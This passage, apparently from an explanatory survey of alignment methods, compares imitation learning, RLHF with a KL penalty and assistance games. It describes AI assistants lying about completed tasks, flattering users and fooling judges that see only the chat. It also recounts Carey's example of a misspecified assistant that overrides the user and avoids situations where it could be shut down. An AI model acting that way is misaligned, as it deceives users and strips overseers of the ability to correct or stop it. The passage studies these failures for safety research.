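All these failures come from searching for behaviour that scores well, which behaviour cloning does not do. With enough data, an imitator lies about a booking only as often as its demonstrators did in the same situation, and if none of them lied, training does not reward it for starting. This is the main safety argument for staying close to human behaviour and a reason for the KL penalty in RLHF. With that penalty, the best policy can multiply the probability of a response by at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. A lie that starts at a probability of one in a million could rise to about 2%, but one that starts at one in a thousand could become almost certain.

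However, people also flatter and deceive, and a model that imitates them will copy this. Shapira and colleagues' result also implies that RL makes the assistant less sycophantic than the model it started from if the reward reliably favours corrections. This is consistent with OpenAI's belief that its main reward had been restraining sycophancy.

Imitation learning can also make a model overconfident. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to disprove mathematical statements, with the option of giving no answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the model never declined to answer and confidently produced wrong counterexamples. After RL, it declined 10% of the time when a wrong attempt and no answer received the same score, but only 2% when attempts received partial credit. The reward came from an automatic check rather than people's approval, so the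 result supports reward training only where someone can write such a check.

The argument for imitation also fails if developers use users' ratings to choose which examples the assistant copies, because this filtering still rewards approval. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues replaced their RL method with a version of filtered fine-tuning and got similar results. An assistant that copies unfiltered examples from honest helpers avoids the pressure to win approval, but the examples limit how helpful it can be.

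### What assistance games fix and what they still assume

In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the user's goal is met, not on whether the user is pleased. An assistant that lies about having booked a ticket earns no reward, because the user still has no ticket. Laidlaw and colleagues make this argument for their proposed chat version of the game. In a coding version with tests the user can't see, the assistant would also have a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice.

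This removes the reward for fooling the user, but someone still has to measure success. A judge that has the task description but reads only the chat would also accept the false claim that the booking succeeded. It needs access to the error message or a way to check for the ticket. The goals also have to include everything that matters to users. The Minecraft reward counts correct blocks, so it is the same whether the user wants to build the roof themselves or wants the assistant to build it.

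The assistant also needs a reasonably accurate model of how people act on their goals. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the concern that a wrong model of behaviour could lead to systematically wrong conclusions about what people want. Users' corrections may not help, because the assistant interprets them with the same model.

A wrong set of possible goals is harder to recover from. Under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the user does. Suppose an assistant considers only red and blue walls, but the user wants green. When the user breaks a red block, the assistant switches to blue, and when the user breaks a blue one, it switches back to red, never trying green however many times the user corrects it.

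*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses an error of this kind to challenge a claimed safety advantage of assistance games. An assistant that is unsure about the goal has a reason to obey an order to shut down, because the order is evidence that its plan is bad. In Carey's example, one option is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the user, a safer option is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the assistant believes the first option is worth either 2 or 54. It assigns the right probabilities to the two cases but doesn't consider the true value of −50 possible. It therefore rates the first option above both alternatives, whatever the user says.

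The error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even with the best possible instructions, the user's average result is about −1. If the designers force the assistant to obey a shutdown order, the user can ask for the safer option and shut the assistant down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But when Carey gave the faulty assistant a way to avoid situations in which the user could shut it down, the assistant avoided them.

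Carey also considered an assistant that follows the user's suggestions for a while and continues to follow them if it can't predict them well. This catches some errors, but it can fail if the assistant treats two different actions as the same, because the assistant could then predict the suggestions perfectly and still choose the wrong action. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown mechanism whose code people can verify, in an assistant that has no incentive to disable it. Carey considers such a design feasible within assistance games but did not construct one.
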